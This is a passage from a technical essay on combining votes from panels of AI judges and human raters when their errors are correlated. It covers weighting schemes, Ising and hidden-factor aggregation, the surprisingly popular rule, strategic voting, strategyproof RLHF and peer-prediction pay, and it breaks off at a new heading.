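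They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the answers. A developer asks two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The developer can extend the order-swapping check for single raters to pairs in the same way, since two raters who both pick the first output in both orders are both wrong in one of them. Neither check catches the more worrying kind of error, in which raters consistently prefer the wrong answer.

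### More judges

A larger panel doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 models on MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI and got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes, slightly fewer than the nine judges had.

In panels of five and seven judges, replacing one or two of the most accurate members with weaker but less similar ones raised panel accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points in all eight cases. Some of that gain may be luck, because Li and colleagues chose the replacements using the same items on which they measured accuracy.

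Pairwise correlations can also understate how often a whole panel fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, so no method that selects one of the models' answers could exceed 94.8% accuracy. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted that all 67 would fail on about 2% of the problems, compared with the observed 5.2%. Seventeen shared failures are too few for a precise estimate, but the 90% interval for the ratio of observed to predicted failures runs from 1.7 to 3.4.

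Developers who ignore shared errors can also draw the wrong conclusions when they compare two AI systems. Ten judges who vote on 100 comparisons produce 1,000 votes, but not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. Hossain and colleagues resampled such panels and found that in up to 28% of them, the difference between the systems was significant in a test that counted every vote separately but not in one that counted each comparison once.

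### When another opinion helps

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues made an earlier and more optimistic case for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). They had a panel of three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) check whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. On all three question sets, the panel agreed with human checkers more closely than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost. On the first set, its kappa was 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4.

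GPT-4 did badly on that set partly because of its prompt. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa to 0.725, about the same as GPT-3.5's and still below the panel's.

Verga and colleagues report each judge's results separately, although *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* describes this earlier work as comparing the panel with the average judge, which would explain why it favoured panels. The panel beat its best member by 0.014 and 0.004 on two question sets and lost by 0.006 on the third. These results show that three cheap judges can replace an expensive one, but they give little support to the claim that a panel is much better than its best member.

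*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* has a more exact account of when a second model helps a stronger one. Let r be the share of questions that only the weaker model gets right, and Δ the difference between the two models' accuracies. The share that only the stronger model gets right must then be r + Δ. If a weighted vote recovers a fraction α of the first group and spoils a fraction γ of the second, the gain is approximately

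αr − γ(r + Δ).

Each model answered every question 24 times, so the weaker model could change the result when the stronger one gave differing answers. With 40% of the voting weight on the weaker model, α averaged 0.34 and γ 0.165 on a set of graduate-level questions. At those rates, the weaker model helps only if r is roughly as large as Δ or larger. If the stronger model is right 75% of the time, the weaker one 70%, and r is 8%, the vote gains about 0.6 percentage points. If the weaker model is right 65% of the time and r is still 8%, the vote loses 0.3 points.

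Only 20 of the 45 pairs gained on those questions, 11 on a second science benchmark and 7 on a set of digital-forensics tasks. The ordinary error correlation barely predicted which pairs would gain. One reason is that two raters of very different accuracy cannot have a high correlation. The correlation can't exceed 0.41 between a judge who is right 92% of the time and one who is right 66% of the time, so a low correlation may only mean that one rater is much less accurate. Dividing the correlation by its largest possible value gave much better predictions on the first benchmark, but not on the other two. These models were answering questions, and the rates may differ when models judge outputs.

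The stock tips that Zhang collected from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek are an extreme case of correlation. When all three gave a recommendation on the same stock, they all said "buy" about 96% of the time, so they were nearly always right or wrong together. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, while independent models of the same accuracy would be predicted to reach 64.9%. The data cover 177 occasions and at most 24 stocks, mostly in technology, between February and November 2026. Each tip was scored on the stock's return over about a month, so many scoring periods overlap. The correlation of 0.96 reflects that market and those prompts more than AI judges in general.

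### Are people more independent?

The nine-judge study estimates that a panel of ten people is worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. This corresponds to an error correlation of 0.08 to 0.16. However, the study simulated each human panel by drawing ten labels at random from the 100 that each item had received, without tracking individual people across items. The only source of correlation is therefore that some items divide people more than others. This method could not identify a group of raters who all misunderstood the instructions in the same way.

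The definition of a correct answer also favours people. Since the most common human label always counts as correct, a large enough simulated human panel can't be scored as wrong, except on the few items with tied labels. Suppose 60 of the 100 people misread a sentence that all nine AI judges read correctly. The study would count the 60 as right and record an error shared by all nine judges.

Some of the measured AI errors may be due to faults in the answer key. Of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got "wrong", 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on 22 no label had the support of half the people. Answer keys written by experts can have similar faults. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes one exam question on which 37 models all gave the same "wrong" answer and six more on which 36 did, and it attributes these errors to the test.

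Disputed labels cannot explain all of the correlation among the AI judges. The nine judges had only 2.7 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench, where the answers were fixed in advance. The evidence that AI judges share errors is therefore much stronger than the evidence that people share fewer errors than AI judges do.

Human labels are a reasonable standard when the aim is to learn what people think. Li and colleagues found that 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would estimate the spread of human labels as accurately as their 32 models did on the three language datasets. On a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity, the figure was only 1.5. A few human ratings can therefore be more useful for this purpose than a large AI panel.

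For questions with a correct answer, a developer needs to know about the errors that most people make. Raters may prefer the longer, more confident or more agreeable of two outputs even when it is worse, and a developer who treats the human majority as the truth would count that preference as correct. To detect it, the developer needs comparisons whose answers someone has checked by other means, sorted by, for example, whether the better output is longer. If raters are right 85% of the time when the better output is longer and 55% when it isn't, and both cases are equally common, length alone produces an error correlation of 0.11 between raters.

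Paid raters' errors can also become more correlated when the raters consult a chatbot. Suppose each rater copies an AI tool's answer on 40% of comparisons, chosen at random, and the tool is as accurate as the raters. If they all use the same tool, their error correlation is 0.4² = 0.16, as in the opinion-leader model. If they use different tools whose errors have correlation ρ, the raters' error correlation is 0.16ρ, or about 0.09 for tools as similar as GPT, Claude and Grok were on RewardBench. Raters would probably ask for help on the hardest comparisons, where the tools are most likely to be wrong together.

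AI judges would also be harder to evaluate if today's raters copied chatbots' answers. The answer key would then count some errors that AI models share as correct, and AI judges would appear more accurate and more independent than they are. The labels in MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI date from 2020 or earlier, before chatbots were in common use.

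## Voting rules that allow for correlated errors

When raters share errors, the developer can look at the whole pattern of votes instead of adding them up one by one. If each output was equally likely to be better before the vote, Bayes' rule gives

odds for A = P(this pattern of votes | A is better) / P(this pattern of votes | B is better).

The best possible rule is to choose A whenever these odds exceed 1, however the errors depend on one another. If the errors are independent, this rule is a weighted majority vote with log-odds weights. If they aren't, it may not match any weighted majority vote.

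### When the majority should lose

In the earlier panel, raters are right 80% of the time on ordinary comparisons and 30% of the time on the misleading tenth. With 101 raters, an ordinary comparison typically ends about 81 to 20 in favour of the better output, and a misleading one about 71 to 30 in favour of the worse. A 71–30 result is therefore more likely to come from a misleading comparison than an ordinary one. The best rule follows the majority if it has at least 72 votes and otherwise chooses the other output. By a normal approximation, this rule's accuracy is about 0.94, compared with 0.90 for simple majority, and the best rule's accuracy approaches 1 as the panel grows.

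So the limit of 0.90 applies to majority voting, not to every rule that uses the votes. But to exceed it, the developer has to know in advance how competent the raters are on each kind of comparison. If raters were right 20% of the time on misleading comparisons, the votes on both kinds would split about 80 to 20, and no rule could distinguish them.

Shapley and Grofman give an example with three raters. One is sure to be wrong, but nobody knows which, and the other two are each right with probability 0.9. A unanimous verdict must therefore be wrong. Simple majority is right with probability 0.81, while following 2–1 majorities and reversing unanimous verdicts is right with probability 0.82. They also prove that when n raters are statistically interchangeable, weighted voting is best if and only if, for every k above n/2, exactly k right votes are more likely than exactly n − k.

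The ideal rule needs a great deal of data. With n raters, there are 2ⁿ patterns of right and wrong judgments, so even if the pattern doesn't depend on which output is better, the developer must estimate 2ⁿ − 1 probabilities. That is 511 for nine raters and about 275 billion for 38. If only pairwise correlations matter, the developer needs just n competences and n(n − 1)/2 correlations, which is 45 numbers for nine raters and 741 for 38.

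Even that can be too many, because test sets are often small. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, mentions one with 360 items and calculates when a set is large enough. Errors in estimating a rule's parameters from N items lower its accuracy by about κ/N, where κ depends on the model. If perfect estimates would make the rule more accurate than simple averaging by Δ, it is worth using only when N exceeds κ/Δ. Ahn's model treats judges as independent once an output's quality is fixed, so it can't correct shared errors, but the same trade-off applies to rules that can.

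### Counting near-duplicates as one

Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing the raters into blocs so that errors may be correlated within a bloc but are independent between blocs. Whoever is pooling the judgments finds the best rule for each bloc, works out how often that rule is right, and treats the bloc as a single rater with that competence. Shapley and Grofman expect this to work well even when errors are slightly correlated between blocs.

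In their example, nine raters form three groups like the one above, each with one member who is sure to be wrong. A simple majority of all nine is right with probability 0.886. Taking a majority in each group and then a majority of the three groups raises this to 0.905. No set of weights on the nine individual votes can reproduce this two-stage rule. In the earlier panel with two raters who always agree, merging the pair before applying log-odds weights raises accuracy from 0.800 to 0.847.

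Merging loses some information if the raters usually but not always agree. Suppose two raters each have a competence of 0.8, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. They are both right 72% of the time and both wrong 12% of the time. When they agree, the odds that they are right are therefore 6 to 1, so their joint verdict should get a weight of 1.79. This is more than the 1.39 for one rater but much less than the 2.77 for two independent raters who agree.

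Finding the blocs is harder. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* kept only the best judge from each of seven model families, and the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Having two fewer judges explains part of the fall, but the average correlation must also have risen, from 0.39 to about 0.44. The study's explanation is that the best judges make their errors on the same hard items. Measured errors are therefore a better guide to blocs than company names, although a panel whose members are all moderately correlated with one another has no clear blocs.

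### Weighting by the inverse of the correlation matrix

Another approach uses all the pairwise correlations at once. It looks for the weights that make the expected margin for the right answer as large as possible relative to the margin's standard deviation. The solution is

w = Σ⁻¹d,

where d lists each rater's competence minus one half and Σ is the covariance matrix of their errors. If the raters are equally competent, only the inverse of the correlation matrix matters. The method resembles the way investors spread money across shares whose prices move together.

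For example, two raters might have this record over 1,000 comparisons:

| | Rater 2 right | Rater 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 right | 739 | 61 |
| Rater 1 wrong | 11 | 189 |

The two raters have competences of 0.80 and 0.75, and their error correlation is 0.8. The formula gives rater 2 a slightly negative weight, even though rater 2 is right three times out of four. This is correct because disagreement is a sign that whatever usually misleads both raters is absent, which makes rater 1 more likely to be right. The odds that rater 1 is right are 739 to 189, or 3.9, when the two agree, and 61 to 11, or 5.5, when they disagree.

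If a third rater with a competence of 0.8 and independent errors is added, the best rule is to follow rater 3 when the first two agree and rater 1 when they disagree. This rule has an accuracy of 0.803, compared with 0.797 for simple majority.

That small gain depends on the 11 comparisons that only rater 2 got right. In a test with 200 gold questions, the developer would expect about two that only rater 2 got right and about 12 that only rater 1 got right. If chance produced four instead of two, the odds in favour of rater 1 after a disagreement would appear to be 3 to 1, and rater 2's weight would become positive. The method is unstable because the more alike two raters are, the more their weights depend on a few disagreements.

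Results on real panels are mixed. In the nine-judge tests, weights of this kind helped on one dataset and did worse than simple majority on another. In *JudgeMoE* (2026), weights based on error covariances in validation data were the strongest of the baselines that used the same weights for every item. Shrinking the estimated correlations towards zero is a common way to make the weights more stable, but it gives up some of the possible gain.

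### Ising aggregation

An Ising model, which physicists first used to describe magnets, assigns each pair of raters a coupling. The coupling is positive if the two tend to say yes together and negative if they tend not to. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* uses such models for yes-or-no questions like "is this comment toxic?" If xᵢ is 1 when rater i says yes and 0 otherwise, the log odds for yes are

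b + Σ aᵢxᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where the second sum runs over pairs of raters. Each bᵢⱼ is the pair's coupling when the true answer is yes minus its coupling when the true answer is no. These terms make the rule quadratic, so two yes votes together can count for more or less than the sum of their separate weights. If two models both tend to mistake rude but harmless comments for toxic ones, for instance, their bᵢⱼ may be negative.

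If the couplings are the same whichever answer is true, the pairwise terms cancel and leave an ordinary weighted vote, with weights that allow for the correlations. This happens in a pairwise model of comparisons where "A" and "B" are arbitrary labels, because swapping the labels turns one case into the other. The quadratic rule is therefore more useful for questions about toxicity, where the two answers are not interchangeable, than for choosing the better of two outputs.

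To fit the model without known answers, the developer uses expectation-maximisation, as with Dawid–Skene. With six judges, the quadratic version has 42 weights and couplings to fit. Six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, gave these accuracies:

| Task | Simple majority | Weights assuming independence | Ising, same couplings | Ising, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
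| Is the comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is the summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

Gains of seven or eight percentage points over weights that assume independence are large, and they came from 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items per task. One of the paper's theoretical examples is a less convincing guide to practice, because two of its three raters are worse than chance and the voting pattern it considers occurs on only about one item in 400. For that pattern, the Ising model gives "yes" a probability of 4%, while a model that assumes independence gives it 97%.

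The method also cannot verify that the hidden answer it finds is the right one, because it selects whichever division of items into two groups best explains the votes. If a shared dislike of swearing explains the judges' votes better than toxicity does, the developer may end up with a detector of swearing instead of toxicity.

### Models with a hidden common cause

Many correlations can have a single cause, such as a preference for long answers. Suppose each judge's score is

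score = a × quality + b × length + noise,

where quality and length are unrelated and both have a variance of 1, and a and b can differ between judges. The covariance between judges i and j is then aᵢaⱼ + bᵢbⱼ. With 38 judges, one hidden cause adds 38 numbers to the model instead of 703 correlations.

If all the judges have the same a and the same b, no analysis of their scores can separate quality from length, because the two always appear in the same proportion. The model can separate them only if some judges give length more weight than others do. Even then, the developer must decide which of the two factors is quality.

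*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) splits the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores into two parts, one for a few direct links between judges and one for a small number of hidden factors. It treats the strongest factor as quality and weights judges by how strongly that factor affects their scores. A second version, CARE-Tensor, divides the judges into three groups that are nearly independent once the hidden factors are fixed. It then uses three-way patterns in the groups' scores to estimate how judges score when quality is high or low and a second hidden factor is present or absent.

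They tested panels of 11 to 20 small language models. The first version had the lowest error on each of six datasets with numerical scores. The largest reduction they highlight, 26.8%, is relative to majority voting. On that dataset, averaging the scores was already much better than majority voting, and CARE's error was only about 9% lower than the average's.

CARE-Tensor beat majority voting on all six classification and preference datasets tested, most clearly on a summary-comparison task, with 81.4% accuracy against 60.0%. The first version did worse than majority voting on three of the six, including one where it scored 54.3% against 62.6%. A developer without known answers to check against might not notice that they had picked the wrong version.

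The method depends on quality being the strongest shared influence on the judges' scores. If the judges all respond more strongly to length, the method will treat length as quality and favour the judges most biased towards it. When this is a risk, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify which factor represents quality. This works only if the human raters don't share the bias.

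### Asking raters to predict the other answers

Raters may know that a mistake is common even when they can't prove it is wrong. In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule that uses this knowledge. Each rater gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than the raters predicted on average.

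Suppose output A contains a citation that is equally likely to be genuine or invented. Output A is better than output B if the citation is genuine and worse if it is invented. If it is genuine, 90% of raters find it convincing. If it is invented, 60% still do. Raters who find it convincing put the probability that it is genuine at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, so they vote for A. The others put the probability at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2 and vote for B. A large panel therefore always chooses A and is wrong whenever the citation is invented.

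If the raters know these percentages, those who vote for A expect A to get 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of the votes, and those who vote for B expect A to get 66%. When the citation is invented, the average prediction for A is 73%, but A gets only 60%, so B is surprisingly popular and the rule correctly picks it. When the citation is genuine, the average prediction for A is 77% and A gets 90%, so the rule correctly picks A.

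A developer who knew the two percentages could get the same result by requiring 75% of the vote for A. Under the surprisingly popular rule, the developer doesn't need to know them because the raters supply this knowledge, but the raters must have it and report it honestly. If they instead expected 90% of the others to agree with them, the average prediction for A would be 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58%. A's actual 60% would exceed this prediction, so the rule would choose A, the wrong output. The rule also fails if an invented citation convinces as many raters as a genuine one, because the votes then contain no information about whether the citation is genuine.

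Ai and colleagues adapted the surprisingly popular rule to language models in 2025. They estimate from past answers how likely one model is to give an answer when another has given it, instead of asking for predictions. They call this second-order information, and estimating it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Their own rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity, reverses the comparison by using the predictions that would follow if the other models had answered differently. In a simulation with four independent raters whose competences ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, it was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 85.1% for simple majority and 79.9% for the surprisingly popular rule.

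When there are two options in random order, the surprisingly popular rule and the inverse rule both become weighted votes. The first weights each model by how often it disagrees with the others on average, and the second by how often it agrees. Like Dawid–Skene, the inverse rule therefore gives more weight to models that agree, even when their agreement comes from shared errors. The 2017 method, by contrast, can recover an answer that most raters reject.

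Tests on real models fit this account. On a multiple-choice benchmark, Ai and colleagues selected 13,886 questions on which at least two of four models gave the same wrong answer. Majority voting got 17.2% of them right and the inverse rule 18.7%. A third method used agreement between the models to estimate their accuracies, then weighted their votes in the way that would be best if their errors were independent. It got only 24.8% right.

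### Changing what the raters know

A developer can try to prevent shared errors instead of correcting for them after the vote. The earlier panel of 11 raters, who all see the same, sometimes misleading evidence, reaches an accuracy of 0.891. The developer could add two people who each check the facts in a different source and are right 85% of the time, with errors independent of the panel's and of each other's. If the panel counts as one vote and each checker as another, the majority of the three votes is right with probability 0.950.

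The checkers help because they have different information. Different instructions alone may not help much, since rewording the prompt barely changed the correlations in the nine-judge panel. Halving that panel's average correlation, from 0.39 to 0.20, would raise its number of effective votes from 2.2 to 3.5.

The mathematics behind the inverse-correlation weights also gives a way to choose new raters. Let s be a rater's edge over chance divided by the standard deviation of a single vote, (p − 1/2)/√(p(1 − p)). Adding a candidate to an existing panel, treated as one rater, raises the square of the best ratio of expected margin to standard deviation by

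(s₂ − ρs₁)²/(1 − ρ²),

where s₁ belongs to the panel, s₂ to the candidate, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. For a panel with an accuracy of 0.9, a candidate with a competence of 0.85 and a correlation of 0.6 adds 0.05. A candidate with a competence of only 0.7 but independent errors adds 0.19, nearly four times as much. One such candidate could not outvote the panel, so the difference matters only if the developer can find several.

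Programs can serve as such raters. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write 30 small programs, each scoring one aspect of an answer, such as its structure or readability. They added these to a panel of language models one at a time, each time choosing the program that most reduced the error on validation data. After eight additions, CARE's error was 15.2% lower than majority voting's. It was already about 11% lower without the programs, so most of the advantage probably came from the pooling method. A program that measures readability adds less new evidence than one that runs an answer's code or looks up its citations.

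## Raters who vote strategically

The rules described so far assume that raters vote for the option they believe is correct. Raters may see a reason to vote differently even when they all want the panel to be right. Some raters may instead want a particular output to win, or care mainly about their pay or their influence on later decisions.

### When everyone wants the right answer

Suppose three raters compare outputs A and B, which are equally likely to be the better one. All three see A first and have the position bias from the earlier example. A rater's evidence points to A with probability 0.9 when A is better, and to B with probability 0.6 when B is better. Given which output is better, the raters' errors are independent. A simple majority decides, and the raters care only about whether that decision is right.

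A rater whose evidence points to A should think A is better with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4) = 0.69. But this rater's vote changes the result only if it is pivotal, which means that the other two disagree. If the others vote sincerely, they split with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 when A is better and 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 when B is better. Given a split, the probability that A is better is therefore

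0.9 × 0.18 / (0.9 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.48) = 0.46.

B is more likely to be better in the only situation where the rater's vote matters, so the rater should vote for B even while believing A is better. If one rater always votes for B and the others vote sincerely, the panel's accuracy rises from 0.810 to 0.825. If two or three raters reason this way, B wins every comparison and accuracy falls to 0.500.

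Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, used this kind of reasoning to challenge the usual proofs of Condorcet's theorem, which assume sincere voting. Even when all voters want the same thing, sincere voting may not be a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no voter can gain by changing only their own.

In the example, the developer can make sincere voting rational again by choosing A only if all three raters vote for it. A vote is then pivotal when the other two raters favour A. A rater whose evidence also points to A should think A is better with probability 0.92. A rater whose evidence points to B should still think B is better, with probability 0.096/(0.096 + 0.081) = 0.54. In either case the rater should vote sincerely, and accuracy rises to 0.833.

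Unanimity works here because it is the best rule for these raters' sincere votes. In *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002) prove that such a rule never gives a single rater a reason to deviate from sincere voting. Suppose a rater could make the panel more accurate by, say, always voting for B. The developer could then change the rule to count all of that rater's votes as votes for B. The new rule would do better than the old one on sincere votes, so the old one was not the best. Correct log-odds weights, with the right constants for prior odds and stakes, therefore also make sincere voting an equilibrium.

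Equal weights can give raters who want the panel to be right a reason to vote insincerely, even with the best possible threshold. Suppose 45% of responses are harmful, one rater is always right, and a second is right 95% of the time. The developer follows them when they agree and otherwise chooses "harmless", the more common answer. The weaker rater can make the panel perfect by always voting "harmful", because the stronger one then decides every case. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich proved that if anyone on an equally weighted panel has such a reason to vote insincerely, so does at least one of its least competent members.

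This problem does not arise if the two options are symmetric, with equal prior odds, equal stakes, and raters who are equally reliable whichever option is correct. A rater is then just as likely to be pivotal when A is better as when B is, so being pivotal is no evidence about which is better. In the three-rater example, the developer could create this symmetry by drawing a separate random order for each rater. Sincere voting would then be an equilibrium under simple majority, with an accuracy of 0.844, higher than under the unanimity rule.

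Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich state this result too broadly. They apply it to any rule that treats the options alike, including rules that can count a vote against the option it names. If a developer mistakenly gave a good rater a negative weight, that rater would help the panel by voting for the option they believe is wrong.

An equilibrium can also be less accurate than what raters could achieve by coordinating. With three raters of competence 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 and symmetric options, sincere majority voting has an accuracy of 0.792, and no rater can improve it by acting alone. If the two weaker raters agreed always to cast opposite votes, the best rater would decide every comparison and accuracy would rise to 0.900.

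Because the raters share a goal, the most accurate combination of strategies is always an equilibrium. No rater can improve on it by changing strategy alone. It is also at least as accurate as sincere voting, so if sincere voting would bring a large panel's accuracy to 1, some equilibrium would too. In the example with simple majority and a shared order, the most accurate combination has one rater always voting for B and two voting sincerely. The raters would still have to settle on that equilibrium, which is hard if they cannot talk and each might volunteer to be the one who always votes for B.

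Strategic voting does more damage under a unanimity rule that doesn't suit the raters. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that requiring a unanimous verdict can produce many wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that enlarging the jury can make wrongful convictions more likely. A developer who removes a response only if every rater calls it harmful could have the same problem. Suppose half of all responses are harmful, both kinds of error are equally bad, and each of 12 raters is right with probability 0.7. If they vote sincerely, the panel removes about one harmless response in two million but misses nearly 99% of the harmful ones.

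A rater who thinks a response is harmless can reason that this vote matters only if the other 11 have all voted "harmful", in which case they are probably right. If all such raters voted "harmful", though, the votes would contain no information. In the symmetric equilibrium where votes still depend on the evidence, these raters vote "harmful" with some probability s that makes them indifferent:

0.3 × (0.7 + 0.3s)¹¹ = 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7s)¹¹.

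The solution is s = 0.82, at which the 12-rater panel removes 21% of harmless responses and misses 48% of harmful ones. With three raters the figures are 14% and 50%, so adding nine raters makes wrongful removals more common. If the developer instead required seven votes out of 12, sincere voting would be an equilibrium and the error rates would be 4% and 12%.

Real jurors talk before they vote, and *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* extends these models to include communication and mistrials. If raters with a common goal first told one another what they had seen, none would need to infer the others' evidence by assuming their own vote was pivotal.

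Paid raters probably seldom vote strategically. They would have to know the voting rule, the number of other raters and the errors those raters tend to make, and care enough about the pooled label to work out the consequences. Strategic voting is more plausible on a small expert panel that knows its voting rule. When a developer collects only one rating per comparison, that rating always decides the label, so the rater learns nothing from being pivotal.

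### When raters want different outputs to win

A rater might want an AI system to favour a political party or recommend a particular product. In a single comparison between two outputs, with fixed, positive weights on the votes, such a rater has no reason to misreport a preference, because voting for the preferred output can only help it. The vote therefore reveals what the rater wants, though it may be a poor guide to which output is better.

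Reward learning loses this protection because it combines many comparisons into one set of scores. In the earlier example with three colours, red came top because it won seven individual comparisons and blue won six. If two of blue's supporters falsely said they preferred green to red, red's total would drop to five and blue would come top. Those two raters would lose nothing they care about, because the comparison they lie about doesn't include blue.

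*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how far a developer can prevent raters from answering strategically. In its model, each of k raters values outputs by a weighted sum of known features, such as accuracy and warmth, with weights that differ between raters. Every rater judges n fixed comparisons according to the Bradley–Terry model, but may answer as if they had different weights. The developer wants the trained system whose outputs have the highest average value to the raters. A training method is strategyproof if each rater does best by answering honestly, whatever the others report.

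Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that two existing methods for learning from diverse raters are not strategyproof. In one of their examples, rater 1 cares only about one feature, say accuracy, and rater 2 only about another, say warmth. Output A scores 0.5 on both features, while output B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. If both raters report honestly, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the system learns to produce A. If rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, A's apparent total falls to 0.5, below B's 0.75, and the system learns to produce B. This raises rater 1's value from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers rater 2's from 0.5 to 0.

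A single rater can do much more harm than that. Suppose rater 1 slightly prefers output B, everyone else mildly prefers output A, and B has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about. By pretending to care intensely about that feature, rater 1 can outweigh all the others combined and leave the group with almost none of the value it could have had. The fit estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently a rater chooses, so a rater can fake an intense preference by always favoring that feature.

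Making a method fully strategyproof can also greatly reduce the value of its output to the raters. If the best output has an average value of nearly 1 to the k raters, any strategyproof method loses at least (k − 1)/k of that value in the worst case, however many comparisons the developer collects. With five raters, the worst-case loss is at least 80%.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. It states that when an election has at least three possible winners, the only strategyproof rule is dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their first choice. Kleine Buening and colleagues convert each ballot into values of about 1 for the voter's first and second choices and about 0 for everything else. Any strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must have a dictator or choose only between two fixed outputs.

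Suppose the dictator ranks A first and B second, while the other four raters rank B first and A last. The method picks A, with an average value of 0.2, although B is worth nearly 1 to everyone. Choosing between two fixed outputs is no better, because everyone may consider both worthless. Choosing the dictator at random doesn't help either if each rater has a different favourite and all of them rank B second.

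This is a worst case, and raters who mostly agree would lose far less. The theorem also assumes that raters could have any preferences, so it may not apply if a developer restricts the problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues do this by assuming that a system can have more or less of each feature independently of the others. Their method fits separate weights for each rater and takes the median weight on each feature. It then accounts for estimation error by choosing the system that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

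Suppose five raters put weights of −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 on warmth. Both the mean and the median are 0.3, so the system should be warm. If the first rater claims a weight of −5, the mean drops to −0.66, but the median stays at 0.3. Under the independence assumption, only the sign of the median matters, and no rater can change that sign in their favor by exaggerating.

With n comparisons per rater and d features, the most a rater can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The gain also depends on how well each rater's comparisons cover the behaviour the system could learn. However, independence between features is a strong assumption. Outputs A and B in the two-rater example violate it, because the developer cannot get B's accuracy without losing A's warmth.

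The paper's claim that the method approaches the best possible system as raters and comparisons increase also requires the median weight in a large group to be close to the mean. The proof assumes this, but the two can be far apart if opinions are skewed. In the Pell Grants example, most users lose a little from seeing the information and a minority gain a lot, so the mean is 1.2 and the median is −1, however many users the developer asks. The method would leave the information out, because using the median limits the influence of people who really care a lot as well as those who pretend to.

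### Pay for agreement

Many paid raters have no stake in which output wins, but they care about bonuses and keeping the job. Paying them for agreeing with one another, as a substitute for rewarding accuracy when nobody knows the right answers, rewards them for predicting the other votes.

In the earlier citation example, raters who realize the citation is invented believe, correctly, that output B is better. But they also expect 66% of the others to vote for A. If their bonus depends on matching another rater, they should vote for A too. If the 40% who spotted the problem all do so, the whole panel votes for the wrong output. The surprisingly popular rule can then no longer identify the right answer, because it needs their votes for B.

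Peer prediction tries to fix the payment. It treats a rater's report as a bet on what another rater will say, as *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) explains. In the citation example, an honest vote for A implies a 78% chance that another rater votes for A, while an honest vote for B implies 66%. The developer therefore enters 78% or 66% as the rater's prediction and pays, for instance,

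1 − (outcome − prediction)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the other rater votes for A and 0 otherwise. This payment is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when the prediction equals what the rater believes. A rater who sees through the citation expects 0.776 from voting for B and 0.761 from voting for A, so honesty pays slightly better.

Everyone voting for A regardless of the evidence is also an equilibrium, and it earns each rater 1 − 0.22² ≈ 0.952, more than any of them would expect from honest voting. The 2016 paper therefore penalizes raters when they all give the same answer. The developer also needs to know the 78% and 66% figures in advance.

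*Carrot and Stick* (2024) adapts peer prediction to comparisons. Each rater gains 2 units for agreeing with one peer and loses 2 for agreeing with another. The developer chooses the peers so that an honest rater is more likely to agree with the first. If everyone always gives the same answer, the bonus and the penalty cancel, so this strategy earns nothing.

The two peers can be a rater who compared a third output, C, with B and one who compared C with A. If A is better than B, C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. A rater who prefers A to B can therefore be rewarded for agreeing with a peer who prefers C to B, and penalized for agreeing with one who prefers C to A. Suppose all orders of the three outputs are equally likely. If A is better than B, C beats B with probability 2/3 and beats A with probability 1/3. Raters who never make mistakes would then earn an average of 2 × (2/3 − 1/3)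 = 0.67 per comparison, raters with a competence of 0.8 would earn 0.24, and raters who guess would earn nothing.

*Carrot and Stick* proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium under this payment, and that it pays at least as well as any other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy. The theorem covers only strategies based on the rater's own judgment of the outputs. Peer prediction can discourage guessing, but it cannot distinguish raters who agree about quality from raters who coordinate on a shortcut. For example, if they all chose the longer output, they would never misjudge which one was longer, and they would earn 0.67 instead of 0.24 for less work.

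### Checking effort and paying for it

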